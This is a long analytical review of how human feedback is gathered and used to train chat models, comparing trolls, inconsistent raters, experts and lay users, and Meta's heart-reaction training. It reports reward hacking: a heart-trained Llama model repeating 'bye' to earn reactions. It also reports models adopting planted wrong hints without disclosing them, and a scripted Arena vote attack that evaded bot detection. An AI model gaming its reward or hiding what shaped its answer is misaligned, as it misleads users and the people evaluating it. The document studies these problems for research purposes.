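Some users give feedback they don't mean. Xu and colleagues report that about 30% of BlenderBot's participants tried to trick the bot or sent it toxic messages. They counted a conversation as adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, a cutoff they call relatively arbitrary. Much of these users' feedback still looked sincere. Of the messages these users liked, crowdworkers rated 81% as good, compared with 92% of the messages other users liked.

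Xu and colleagues also trained reward models on the two kinds of feedback. A model trained on the public's thumbs correctly labelled 80.7% of test messages as good or bad, and removing suspicious users raised this to 82.0%. A model trained on crowdworkers' labels reached 88.8% with about a quarter as many labels. But the test used only messages on which three crowdworkers agreed, so it favoured the model trained on crowdworkers' labels. The public's feedback was more useful than one would expect from these figures. When the researchers used the reward models to train a small chatbot, the share of good replies rose from 83.3% to 89.5% with the public's feedback alone, and to 90.4% when they added crowdworkers' labels and safety data. The model that scored the replies was trained partly on crowdworkers' labels.

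Meta filtered out suspicious users by relying on the fact that trolls tend to be repeat offenders. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier on part of the data, used it to predict the remaining labels, and discarded all users whose labels disagreed with the predictions too often. Then they discarded any other labels that disagreed. They tested this on messages labelled safe or unsafe, with half of the simulated users reversing 80% of their labels. The filter reduced the final classifier's error rate from 31% to 12%. But when trolls sent only subtly unsafe messages and marked them all as safe, the filter raised the error rate from 21% to 28%.

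The safety labels in that test had right answers, but preferences often don't, so a filter that removes people for disagreeing with the majority would also remove honest users with unusual tastes. This could create a population gap where none existed.

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, describe the same difficulty at Arena, the public voting site. They asked four computer science students to compare answers to open-ended questions, with clear criteria and unlimited time. The students' agreement never exceeded 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and was often near zero. If conscientious judges disagree this much, Arena can't identify careless voters by their disagreement. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing each user's overall ranking of models instead, because people agree more about models than about single answers.

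The researchers also tested how much bad votes could change the rankings. They took 55,000 real votes on 64 models, treated them as correct, and replaced some with random ones. When 10% were random, one of three test models rose from 39th to 34th place, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed at 21st. When the 10% were hostile votes that always favoured the test model, all three rose by at least four places. To show that such an attack was possible, the researchers used a program to submit 100 votes to the live site, which got past its bot detection. They voted "tie" each time to avoid corrupting the results.

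Random votes pull every win rate towards 50%, so with enough data they should leave the order mostly intact. The five-place moves probably reflect close scores and few votes per model, and the three test models together appeared in under 10% of the comparisons. Hostile votes all push in one direction, so more data helps only if it reduces the attacker's share of the votes. Nobody knows what share of Arena's real votes is careless.

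### Would they answer the same way again?

Even a sincere answer may not reflect a stable opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had rated nearly the same thing twice in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers used a language model to measure how similar the prompts were in meaning, and counted a pair of ratings by one person as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. Of the similar pairs, 20% in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

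One PRISM participant gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. A PluriHarms annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that some answers express no opinion, and that people make up others on the spot from whatever catches their attention.

Removing the highly inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms changed whether the majority rated a prompt harmful in 18.6% of cases. The more consistent half of the annotators also rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Age, politics and other traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't screen for it with a questionnaire.

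These results have other possible explanations. The PluriHarms figures rest on seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs one prompt was worse, so some difference in ratings was appropriate. On the three equivalent pairs, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points. Someone who rates almost everything near 100 will look consistent whether or not they are paying attention, which could explain why consistent annotators seemed stricter. Removing any large group of annotators would reverse some close majorities, so the 18.6% should be compared with the effect of removing the same number at random. In PRISM, participants rated up to four answers side by side on a slider that showed no numbers, so the same reply could earn a different score depending on which answers appeared beside it. A person whose scores drift by 20 points may still score the same answer highest every time. Ghafouri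 and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

The easiest way to check whether people's preferences are consistent is to show some of them the same comparison twice, some weeks apart and with the two responses in reverse order. If many of them change their choice, a small difference in win rate between two groups may not mean much.

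### What changes when different people give the feedback

The most direct way to test whether the choice of feedback givers matters is to vary it. Ali, Zhao and colleagues did this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (AAAI 2026) with the American and German raters mentioned earlier, who judged answers to gender-related prompts. They trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants, and repeated the experiment on seven base models.

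The models trained on liberals' and White participants' ratings scored about 5 points higher on emotional awareness than their counterparts, and the model trained on women's ratings was about 3.5 points less toxic than the one trained on men's. These effects are modest, and how the researchers handled disagreement mattered more. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 24 points, while using a majority vote reduced it by 16.

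Conservative and Black participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than liberal and White participants did, yet the models trained on their ratings showed less emotional awareness. A plausible reason is that lenient ratings leave less for training to correct. An automated judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored every model by the same standard, so no group judged the model trained on its own ratings.

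PRISM covers more countries, and its data come from asking people directly. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among American participants than it did overall, one of Meta's Llama models ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of these differences are probably noise, because Kirk and colleagues found that even random samples of 100 people often disagreed about which of the top ten models was best. Groups also talked about different topics. Older people talked more about elections and travel, for instance, and some models did well on controversial subjects but poorly on everyday ones. Still, people gave different ratings even when their prompts were the same.

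Public votes also differ by language. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, grouped Arena's votes by the language of the prompt. For the five pairs of models with the most disagreement, two randomly drawn language groups favoured different models 42% to 47% of the time, usually English and a language such as Chinese, Polish or Russian. Non-English users strongly preferred Gemini 2.0 Flash to Claude Opus 4 Thinking, although Claude was the stronger model overall. Other pairs showed less disagreement, and people who write in different languages may also ask for different things. But a developer who trains on mostly English feedback and launches worldwide can't assume that users who write in other languages have the same preferences.

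Kirk and colleagues also simulated one group choosing a model for everyone. They let 100 randomly drawn people pick their favourite and then checked how the rest of the sample had rated it. In the US sample, 100 White participants chose at least as well for the population as a whole as 100 representative participants did, but their choice was worse for non-White participants, which an overall average would have hidden. No model would have been most people's favourite, since even the most popular one was a participant's favourite only 45% of the time when it appeared among the first answers they rated.

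## Do expert raters and ordinary users prefer different outputs?

Developers pay for expertise more often than for any other difference between raters. They hire doctors, lawyers and programmers because they expect them to notice what users miss. Testing that expectation requires both groups to judge the same outputs and answer the same question about them, and many studies meet only the first requirement. The lay raters are also seldom general users. They are usually paid readers giving outside ratings.

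### Translation

Early evidence that experts and non-experts judge outputs differently came from machine translation, where the yearly WMT competition ranked systems partly on crowdworkers' scores. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag and colleagues asked professional translators to re-evaluate leading English-to-German and Chinese-to-English systems from the 2020 competition. The professionals' ranking differed substantially from WMT's, and they rated human translations clearly above machine output.

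The professionals marked individual errors and judged how serious each one was, whereas the crowdworkers gave overall scores. The study therefore doesn't show how much of the change in ranking came from the raters' better qualifications and how much from the more careful method. Translation is also unusually hard for lay people to judge. Someone who needs a translation often can't read the original, so a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning looks as good as a correct one.

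### Medicine

Medical studies often ask doctors and patients about different things. In *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026), experts gave physicians' answers 5.0 for accuracy, style and precision, while patients gave them 2.5 for trust, 2.1 for comprehensibility and 2.3 for emotional tone. This gap need not mean that the two groups disagree, because an answer can be correct and still be hard for a patient to follow. The experts' scores also did not vary, which suggests that they treated the physicians' answers as the standard rather than judging them.

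*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design with newer models. Five physicians and ten laypeople read the same answers from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 posts from r/AskDocs, a forum where people ask doctors medical questions. The physicians rated accuracy, completeness, urgency and potential harm. The laypeople rated how easy each answer was to understand, how much they trusted it and whether they could act on it. Because the two groups rated different qualities, the study can show whether laypeople trust the answers that physicians consider safe, but not whether the two groups would choose different answers.

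In *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) had three physicians and three patients with inflammatory bowel disease compare doctors' answers with ChatGPT's on the same 263 questions that patients often ask. The doctors' answers came from a published guide, and ChatGPT's came from GPT-3.5, a 2023 model. Without knowing the source, each evaluator chose the better answer and then rated both from 1 to 5.

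Raters chose ChatGPT's answer in 48.4% of the 1,578 comparisons. Neither group rated either source significantly higher overall, and both found ChatGPT's answers more complete. The physicians rated the doctors' answers as more accurate, while the patients rated ChatGPT's as more accurate. But the physicians' difference was slight, with a p-value of 0.02, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 50. Yan and colleagues discounted a p-value of 0.03 on another measure because they had run so many tests. The physicians also co-wrote the study, and only the patients were required not to have read the guide.

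The two groups shared some standards. All six evaluators chose the same answer for 29 of the 263 questions (the doctors' answer 17 times and ChatGPT's 12 times). If they had chosen at random, they would have agreed on about eight.

Other studies asked only patients or the public. In *Patients prefer ChatGPT to institutional websites for questions on radiation-based imaging exams*, 328 patients in the United States, Switzerland and Lebanon compared GPT-3.5's answers about radiation risk with those from official institutions. On a seven-point scale, they rated ChatGPT 0.70 points higher for satisfaction and 0.65 points higher for trust. Experts in earlier studies had found the two kinds of answer comparable, but they did not use the same rating scales as the patients. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) reports that participants rated even low-accuracy AI answers about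 as highly as doctors' answers. High-accuracy answers scored significantly better than the doctors' on most measures, so accuracy may have affected the ratings, but not enough for participants to rate the low-accuracy answers clearly below the doctors'.

Expertise sometimes makes almost no difference to which answer people prefer. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared answers from physicians and ChatGPT to questions about medication. Evaluators at three levels of expertise chose the physician's answer in 69, 68 and 70 out of 70 cases. They agreed much less about the reasons, with the beginner finding factual errors in 46% of the chatbot's answers, the advanced evaluator in 33% and the expert in 56%. As with InstructGPT and GPT-3, the better answer was easy to spot. The study doesn't show what patients would have chosen, since even the beginner was not a typical patient.

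### Creative writing

The most informative comparison comes from fiction and literary nonfiction. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked experts and ordinary readers the same two questions about the same texts. They prepared 20 sample excerpts, a description of the style and an outline of a passage for each of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Trained writers and three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) then used these materials to write passages of up to 450 words.

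The 28 trained writers also served as the expert readers, but never judged their own work. Nearly all had a master's degree in creative writing or were studying for one. The general readers were 516 college-educated people recruited through Prolific. Readers saw unlabeled human and AI versions of the same passage and chose the better-written one. In a separate task, they also saw the real author's text and chose the version closer to it in style.

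The researchers then finetuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of 30 of the authors and repeated the comparison.

| Share of choices that went to the AI text | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Writing quality, prompted models | 27% | 57% |
| Writing quality, finetuned model | 58% | 70% |
| Closeness to the author's style, prompted models | 29% | 51% |
| Closeness to the author's style, finetuned model | 74% | 80% |

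(For the prompted models, the study reports odds ratios, which convert to the percentages shown here.)

Before finetuning, the trained writers and the general readers reached opposite verdicts on writing quality. Afterwards they agreed on which writing was better, and the gap between them had shrunk from about 30 points to 12. Finetuning used the books and neither group's preferences, but it removed clichés and other habits of AI prose that the trained writers had marked down and the general readers had not. One AI-text detector flagged 97% of the prompted models' excerpts but only 3% of the finetuned model's. The gap between two groups of raters therefore depends on the outputs as well as the people, and it may be different for the next model. Part of the change may have another cause, since the finetuned comparison covered fewer authors and only one of the three models.

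A smaller version of the experiment, reported in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), found no statistically significant difference between experts and lay judges after finetuning. It used 131 lay judges and counted the majority verdict on each pair of texts. Before finetuning, experts preferred the human text in 82.7% of pairs and lay judges in 44.0%. After finetuning, experts preferred the AI text in 62.2% of pairs and lay judges in 68.9%. With 90 pairs, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups is about 14 points, so the test could easily have missed a 12-point gap. In the larger study, by contrast, the gap in judgements of quality was very unlikely to be due to chance.

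Judges also explained their choices. Lay judges praised text that flowed well and was easy to follow. One complained about "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, an author famous for long sentences. Experts wrote longer explanations (126 words on average, compared with 79 for lay judges), quoted particular lines, and discussed the narrator's voice, the imagery and whether the text explained too much.

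These explanations suggest a difference in taste as well as attention. A reader may reasonably dislike long sentences, but that preference is irrelevant if the task is to imitate Wallace. Experts agreed with one another moderately well on quality (0.41 to 0.67, where 0 is chance), while the lay judges in the smaller study agreed much less (0.07 to 0.22). The lay judges may have had varied tastes, chosen carelessly, or both. The experts' agreement could partly reflect a shared background, since they all lived in the United States and most had attended similar writing programmes. One expert admitted in an interview to looking mainly for readability and perhaps choosing the easier text over the more original one.

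### Arena's voters

Arena's voters, unlike the readers in these studies, write the prompts themselves. The site's founders compared the votes with expert judgments in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), whose title was the site's original name. They sampled 160 contests between GPT-4 Turbo and a weaker model, either Llama 2 13B or GPT-3.5 Turbo. The experts were two Berkeley graduate students, who judged the answers without knowing which model wrote them, checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each contest.

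Voters and experts agreed 73% to 83% of the time, which Chiang and colleagues considered high. But GPT-4 Turbo won most of these contests whoever judged, and two people who both usually prefer the same model will often agree by luck. If a voter picks GPT-4 Turbo with probability v and an expert picks it with probability e, and their choices are otherwise unrelated, they will agree with probability

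v × e + (1 − v) × (1 − e)

Voters chose GPT-4 Turbo over Llama 2 in 81.2% of comparisons, and the first expert did so in 89.4%. At those rates, they would agree 75% of the time by chance.

| | Against Llama 2: actual agreement | By luck | Against GPT-3.5: actual agreement | By luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters and first expert | 72.8% | 75% | 73.8% | 67% |
| Voters and second expert | 77.8% | 73% | 83.1% | 71% |
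| The two experts | 89.8% | 79% | 79.4% | 76% |

The calculation excludes ties, which would change it somewhat, but most of the agreement still comes from both groups preferring the stronger model. The result is therefore good evidence that voters can tell a strong model from a weak one, but poor evidence that they judge single answers as the experts do. Voters also chose GPT-4 Turbo less often than the experts did, in 76% to 81% of contests compared with 83% to 89%. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the difference between the two groups to voters' mistakes and missed factual errors.

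Surge AI drew a much harsher conclusion. It reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, a voter preferred an answer that said a 9-inch round cake pan was the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which is nearly twice as large. Surge sells expert annotation, so it benefits when developers lose faith in free public votes. The 52% figure also measures only how often the votes differed from Surge's own judgement. The company doesn't explain how it chose the 500 votes, who reviewed them or how it treated ties.

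Ties could explain much of the 52% disagreement that Surge found. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 27.5% of 135,634 Arena votes from 2025 were ties, including votes that both answers were bad. If Surge's sample had the same share of ties and its reviewers always picked a winner, they would have disagreed with every tie automatically and with only about a third of the other votes. Surge's result would then not be very far from that of Chiang and colleagues. The models in Surge's sample may also have been more evenly matched, which makes disagreement more likely. The cake-pan example shows that some voters miss plain errors, but the 52% is not a reliable estimate of how many.

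Arena's voters aren't typical of the public. Chiang and colleagues expected most of them to be hobbyists and researchers, and Jung and colleagues found that about 30% of prompts concerned software. More than 1,000 prompts were just greetings such as "hi there", and voters still picked a winner in 79% of these cases. Developers comparing experts with ordinary users can't treat the average Arena voter as an ordinary user, particularly on code, where many voters may be professionals.

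### Expert people or expert prompts?

Arena now publishes a ranking called Arena Expert. According to *Studying the Frontier* by LMArena (Arena's name at the time), it includes only the hardest prompts from expert users. Comparing it with the general ranking therefore mixes the effect of who is judging with the effect of what they ask.

Models can score differently in LMArena's general and expert rankings. LMArena used data from 1 December 2025 on 139 models and adjusted both rankings for length and formatting. In the general ranking, Claude Opus 4.5 had 1460 points and Grok 4.1 had 1465, so each would win about half of their contests. In the expert ranking, Claude Opus 4.5 led by 1545 to 1440, which corresponds to a win rate of about 65%. Models that reason at length before answering typically scored 15 points higher in the expert ranking than in the general one, while other models typically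 scored 9 points lower. There were many exceptions. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 gained 85 points without extended reasoning and about 52 with it.

Hard prompts alone could produce some of this movement. If both models answer an easy question correctly, people can only choose between them on style, but a hard question may show which model is more accurate.

Scale AI's ranking offers a partial check, because it classifies people by profession and keeps all their prompts. Its contributors use a chat application for work and personal purposes, and are occasionally invited to compare two answers. Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, extracted each person's latest job title from their CV and analysed 108,176 comparisons. Profession affected which models people preferred, even after the researchers controlled for prompt topic. In 32,535 coding comparisons, software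 engineers favoured Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models more than people in other professions did, which is consistent with Claude Opus 4.5's high rank in Arena Expert.

The effect of profession may be small, though. The test statistic was 305, against an expected 209 if profession made no difference, but with over 100,000 comparisons a modest effect can produce that gap. Even within a topic, the groups' prompts differed greatly. Healthcare professionals asked about surgery and severe psychiatric disorders, while other people asked about sleep, exercise and skin conditions. Of the medical questions that medical professionals asked, 61% were highly difficult. To separate the effect of the people from that of the prompts, Scale or Arena could show one group's prompts and answers to members of the other group, but the second group would then be rating answers to prompts they hadn't written.

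### Knowledge, effort or taste

A developer has to hire experts if they prefer different outputs because they know more. If they only take more time, the developer could pay ordinary people to do the same. Several of the "experts" in these comparisons were careful readers without special knowledge of the subject. The Berkeley students, for example, judged prompts on all sorts of topics. The search engine and the three to five minutes they spent on each comparison probably set them apart from Arena's voters.

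The best evidence on assertive wording comes from *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023). The researchers instructed models to write either confidently or cautiously, then asked crowdworkers to mark the errors. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers carefully annotated 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and missed more when the answer sounded confident. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer.

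Answers that seemed more assertive also got higher overall quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68, although good answers may simply tend to sound confident. The researchers acknowledge that their own annotations were not strictly unbiased, and the models are old. Still, the finding suggests that hurried raters could record an improvement when an update has only made a model sound more confident, without making it more accurate. Raters who check the facts would be harder to fool, whether or not they have a degree in the subject.

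Readers can check an answer only so far when they must rely on the model's explanation. Afolabi and colleagues slipped wrong hints into multiple-choice medical exam questions. The three models they tested adopted the wrong answer 74% to 85% of the time, and ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. A reader who already knows the medicine can reject such an answer, but a layperson who reads only the explanation has less evidence that it is wrong, so knowledge matters more here than careful reading.

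People most readily suspect lay voters of bad judgement about formatting. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied 137,293 French-language votes from Compar:IA, a French government site similar to Arena. They compared the two answers in each contest on bold text, headings, lists, length, vocabulary and other features, controlling for each model's overall strength. For each standard deviation of difference, the answer with more bold text had 11% higher odds of winning, and the one with a more varied vocabulary had 17% higher odds. In an otherwise even contest, those odds mean winning 52.6% and 53.9% of the time.

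Such small advantages add up across a ranking in which many models are close together. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. But the adjusted ranking was not clearly better. Across 38 models, the raw ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with an index of performance on capability tests, compared with 0.64 for the fully adjusted ranking. Bold text may sway voters, or better models may organise their answers better and use bold text to do so. Zilinskas and colleagues point out that only an experiment that varies the presentation while keeping the content fixed could settle this.

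Bold text was associated with 16% higher odds of winning when people voted after a single exchange, and 3% higher odds when they had continued the conversation. The effect of varied vocabulary was nearly the same in both groups. People who spend longer with two models may rely less on appearances, although those who choose to continue may also differ from the rest in other ways.

The French study had no expert group, so it doesn't show that experts would ignore bold text. Experts may like a clear layout as much as anyone. Formatting is unlikely to explain most of the changes in rank in Arena Expert, because LMArena had adjusted both rankings for formatting.

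Some disagreements arise because the prompt leaves too much open. *Diverging Preferences* sorts the reasons annotators disagree into ten categories and finds that most disagreements come from underspecified tasks or differences in response style. A request to "explain statins" doesn't indicate whether the reader is a patient or a medical student, so a doctor and a patient who prefer different explanations may have pictured different readers. A developer can reduce this gap without replacing the raters by telling them who asked the question and why.

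### When experts disagree with one another

A comparison between experts and users is easiest to interpret if the experts agree with each other. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in psychiatry, where a bad answer can be fatal. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 responses from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 to invented messages about mental health problems. They all used the same detailed scoring guide, covering eight aspects of safety and quality.

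The reliability of the three psychiatrists' ratings ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and researchers usually want at least 0.40. They disagreed most about responses on suicide and self-harm, and least about those on attention-deficit disorder. The disagreement was systematic, with some raters consistently stricter than others by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, one psychiatrist put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged in the conversation, and the third stressed the person's cultural background.

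Responses of similar quality can't explain gaps of 1.69 points between raters, although they can also lower reliability by leaving raters little real difference to agree on. Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each outlook is in the profession, but some developers would hire no more than that. A response that urges the user to call a crisis line and then ends the conversation might please the first psychiatrist and worry the second. If a developer swapped one psychiatrist for the other between two evaluations, the measured improvement could change even if the model had not.

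Experts may also be unable to describe the standards they use. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine computing experts who had scored business ideas that AI generated from patents. The researchers asked each expert to write down their criteria, then adapted a small language model to predict that expert's scores. Adding the written criteria to a description of the expert's background made the predictions worse for seven of the nine experts and better for one.

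Perhaps the experts relied on judgements they couldn't put into words. But the model had only 8 billion parameters, and a stronger model or a human assistant might have made better use of the criteria. The experts also wrote the criteria after they had finished scoring, so these may describe how they would like to judge rather than how they did.

When the experts scored some of the proposals again about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were unchanged. The rest all moved by one point, more often up than down. These percentages could come from as few as eight scores, so they are a rough guide at best. But they show that experts, like the annotators in PRISM, don't always repeat their own judgements.

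### Where expertise counts most

Expertise matters most for faults that experts agree on and that a careful layperson could not find, such as a dangerous combination of drugs, a security hole in working code, or a fluent mistranslation. Users may rate such an output highly until it harms them, and asking more users won't reveal the problem. For errors that anyone can look up, such as a wrong cake pan size, a developer may get most of the benefit of expert raters by giving ordinary raters a search engine and enough time.

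Trained writers notice more about prose style than ordinary readers do and can explain their choices better, so they are the right judges for a literary magazine or a model meant to imitate a particular author. A company that sells a general writing assistant has less reason to prefer their taste to that of readers who want text that is easy to follow. The same applies to tone and layout, unless a pleasant presentation hides a mistake.

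A model's responses to people in distress need expert judges, but experts don't share a single standard. Psychiatrists can recognise risks that a lay reader would miss but still disagree about how to weigh them. The developer still has to decide which approach the model should follow, and averaging the psychiatrists' scores may lead to one that none of them would use.

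## What happened when training used one group and testing used the other?

Meta has trained on one group and tested on the other in both directions, using live products. Han and colleagues trained the Meta AI chatbot partly on users' reactions and tracked the downsides with a score learned from expert annotators. For the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, another team took most of the training signal from trained annotators and tested the characters by live users' behaviour. Neither team set out to measure the gap between the two groups, so readers have to work out its size from figures published for other reasons.

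### Training on hearts

Meta AI users can hold a finger on a reply and attach a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was reasonably plentiful, easy to interpret and related to long-term satisfaction. They compared hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down by checking which new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. Users whose first-day heart ratio was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These figures control for several other factors, such as how many prompts the user sent that day.

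The researchers then trained a classifier, P[Love], to estimate the chance that a reply would receive a heart. They used a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation. Because hearts are rare, they oversampled replies with hearts to make up 10% of the examples. Replies without a heart counted as negatives, even if the user had liked them. Despite these crude labels, the classifier ranked a reply with a heart above one without a heart 85% of the time.

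However, P[Love] had learned a narrow signal. Users give hearts mostly in conversations involving companionship, recommendations and personal writing, often at the end. P[Love] was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones. It also gave proper refusals lower scores, because users seldom put a heart on a refusal. Filtering out such examples barely helped, so the researchers kept them and used a separate safety reward to compensate.

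Training used three reward models, each with its own set of prompts. The helpfulness model was trained on expert annotators' choices between pairs of answers, the safety model on annotators' judgements of harmful answers, and the third model, P[Love], on feedback from users. The researchers trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and varied only the weight on P[Love]. In the live A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

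| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in live users' heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongful refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues describe the fall in helpfulness as 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one, but these percentages are hard to interpret because only differences between reward model scores are meaningful. Adding 10 to every score would leave the reward model's predictions unchanged but turn the 16% into 2%. If the scores follow the usual formula for converting differences into choices, the aggressive version's fall of 0.25 means it would win about 44% of comparisons with the baseline, while the moderate version would win about 48%. By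 the annotators' standard, then, the aggressive version was noticeably but not drastically worse.

The heart-trained versions did better on users' reactions, while the baseline did better on the annotators' score. An own-group advantage would produce this pattern, but it could also have arisen even if users and annotators agreed on what makes a good answer. Adding P[Love] cut helpfulness's share of the total weight from 70% to 54%, so training would probably have made less progress on helpfulness whatever the extra objective was. The researchers favour this explanation, which fits the positive correlation between hearts and helpfulness. A fourth version, with the same extra weight on something unrelated to hearts, would have shown how much of the loss came from helpfulness's smaller share alone.

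The judging was also less independent than it looks in the table. The helpfulness model that scored the three versions had been used to train them, and the published results include no new ratings by annotators.

### The goodbye problem

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. The aggressive version used the word four times as often as the baseline. When a user typed gibberish, it said goodbye, then said it again each time the user typed more. Han and colleagues call the repeated goodbyes reward hacking and found clear cases only in the aggressive version. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

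The word "bye" accounts for little of the 28% gain in hearts. If messages containing it still received hearts at twice the average rate, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would add only about 2% to the total. Most of the gain presumably came from a broader change in tone. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Banning "bye" would have left nearly all of the change in personality in place, although it would have removed the most embarrassing symptom.

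The researchers suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, rather than adding the two scores. This would reward a goodbye at the end of a conversation but not in reply to an unclear question. They left this for future work and instead limited the hack by trying several weights and choosing a modest one.

### How secure are the gains?

If users heart one baseline message in a thousand, a million prompts per version yield about 1,000 hearts for the baseline, 1,100 for the moderate version and 1,280 for the aggressive one. Han and colleagues calculate a p-value of 0.034 for the smaller gain and about four in a billion for the larger.

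Their calculation treats every prompt as an independent trial, but Meta randomised users, and one user can send many prompts. Some people hand out hearts freely. If a few more of them land in one group by chance, that group's heart rate rises for reasons unrelated to the model. The usual correction multiplies the variance by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of prompts per user and ρ measures how alike one person's prompts are in whether they lead to a heart (0 means no more alike than prompts from different people).

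The 9.7% gain stops being significant at the 5% level if this factor exceeds 1.17, and with ten prompts per user, a ρ of 0.02 is enough for that. The 28% gain would remain significant up to a factor of almost nine. The 28% gain is therefore fairly solid, while the 9.7% gain is only suggestive. This is awkward because the 9.7% gain came from the moderate version, which the researchers consider a healthy balance.

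### Could the heart score replace a live test?

Before training on P[Love], Han and colleagues tested it on ten earlier models. They averaged each model's P[Love] score over the same 10,000 prompts and compared it with the change in hearts when the model went live. The correlation was 0.95. They concluded that Meta could use the score, alongside checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, to block releases that users would like less.

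A correlation that high is unlikely to be a fluke, even with only ten models. If the models are treated as independent cases, its 95% interval is roughly 0.80 to 0.99. The more serious limitation is that developers had not trained any of the ten to earn hearts. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, a reward model can predict people's choices well on existing outputs and still fail on the unusual ones that training against it produces. For the two heart-trained versions, the average P[Love] score rose by 18% and 33%, compared with live gains of 9.7% and 28%. The score put the two versions in the right order but overstated both gains, though by less than the margin of error.

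Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, works out what a company would need to release a model based on such a score alone. The past launches must be of the same kind as the next one, because mixing kinds can produce a misleading correlation. In one constructed example, the score predicts nothing within either of two groups of launches, yet the correlation across both groups combined is 0.9. A company also needs far more than ten launches. Schultzberg simulated a rule meant to keep harmful or useless changes below 5% of those released. With 100 past launches, the rule missed its target in 20% of simulations, and with 400 it missed in 6%.

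Once a company uses the rule to skip live tests on releases that score well, it no longer finds out whether the score is still reliable for those releases. Schultzberg proposes live-testing a random share of them anyway.

### Training on annotators' choices

*CharacterFlywheel* describes the opposite arrangement. Its models play AI characters that users create and chat with, mostly for entertainment and company. Meta produced 15 versions between March 2024 and March 2025, eight of them after the public launch in July 2024. Annotators read a character's description and a conversation, then chose the more engaging of two replies. In other sessions, they chatted with the character and chose at every turn. Reward models trained on these choices were the main guide for training. Users supplied many of the conversations, but models that predicted users' reactions were only a secondary guide.

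The final test was a seven-day A/B test of each release against its predecessor. "Engagement breadth" is the average share of the test's periods in which a user was active, and "engagement depth" is the average amount of activity among users who were active. Meta doesn't define the activity precisely, though the paper's appendix mentions daily participation and messages sent. Meta calculated the margins of error per user, which avoids the weakness in the heart study.

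Reward models produced the win rates in the table by comparing each release with the previous one. "User traffic" means conversations from the public product, and "internal traffic" means conversations by Meta's researchers, content specialists and contractors.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% ± 1.3 | +3.5% ± 4.4 | 52.2% | 49.7% |
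| 9 | +1.7% ± 1.0 | +1.4% ± 4.5 | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% ± 1.2 | +3.8% ± 3.5 | 63.7% | 65.8% |
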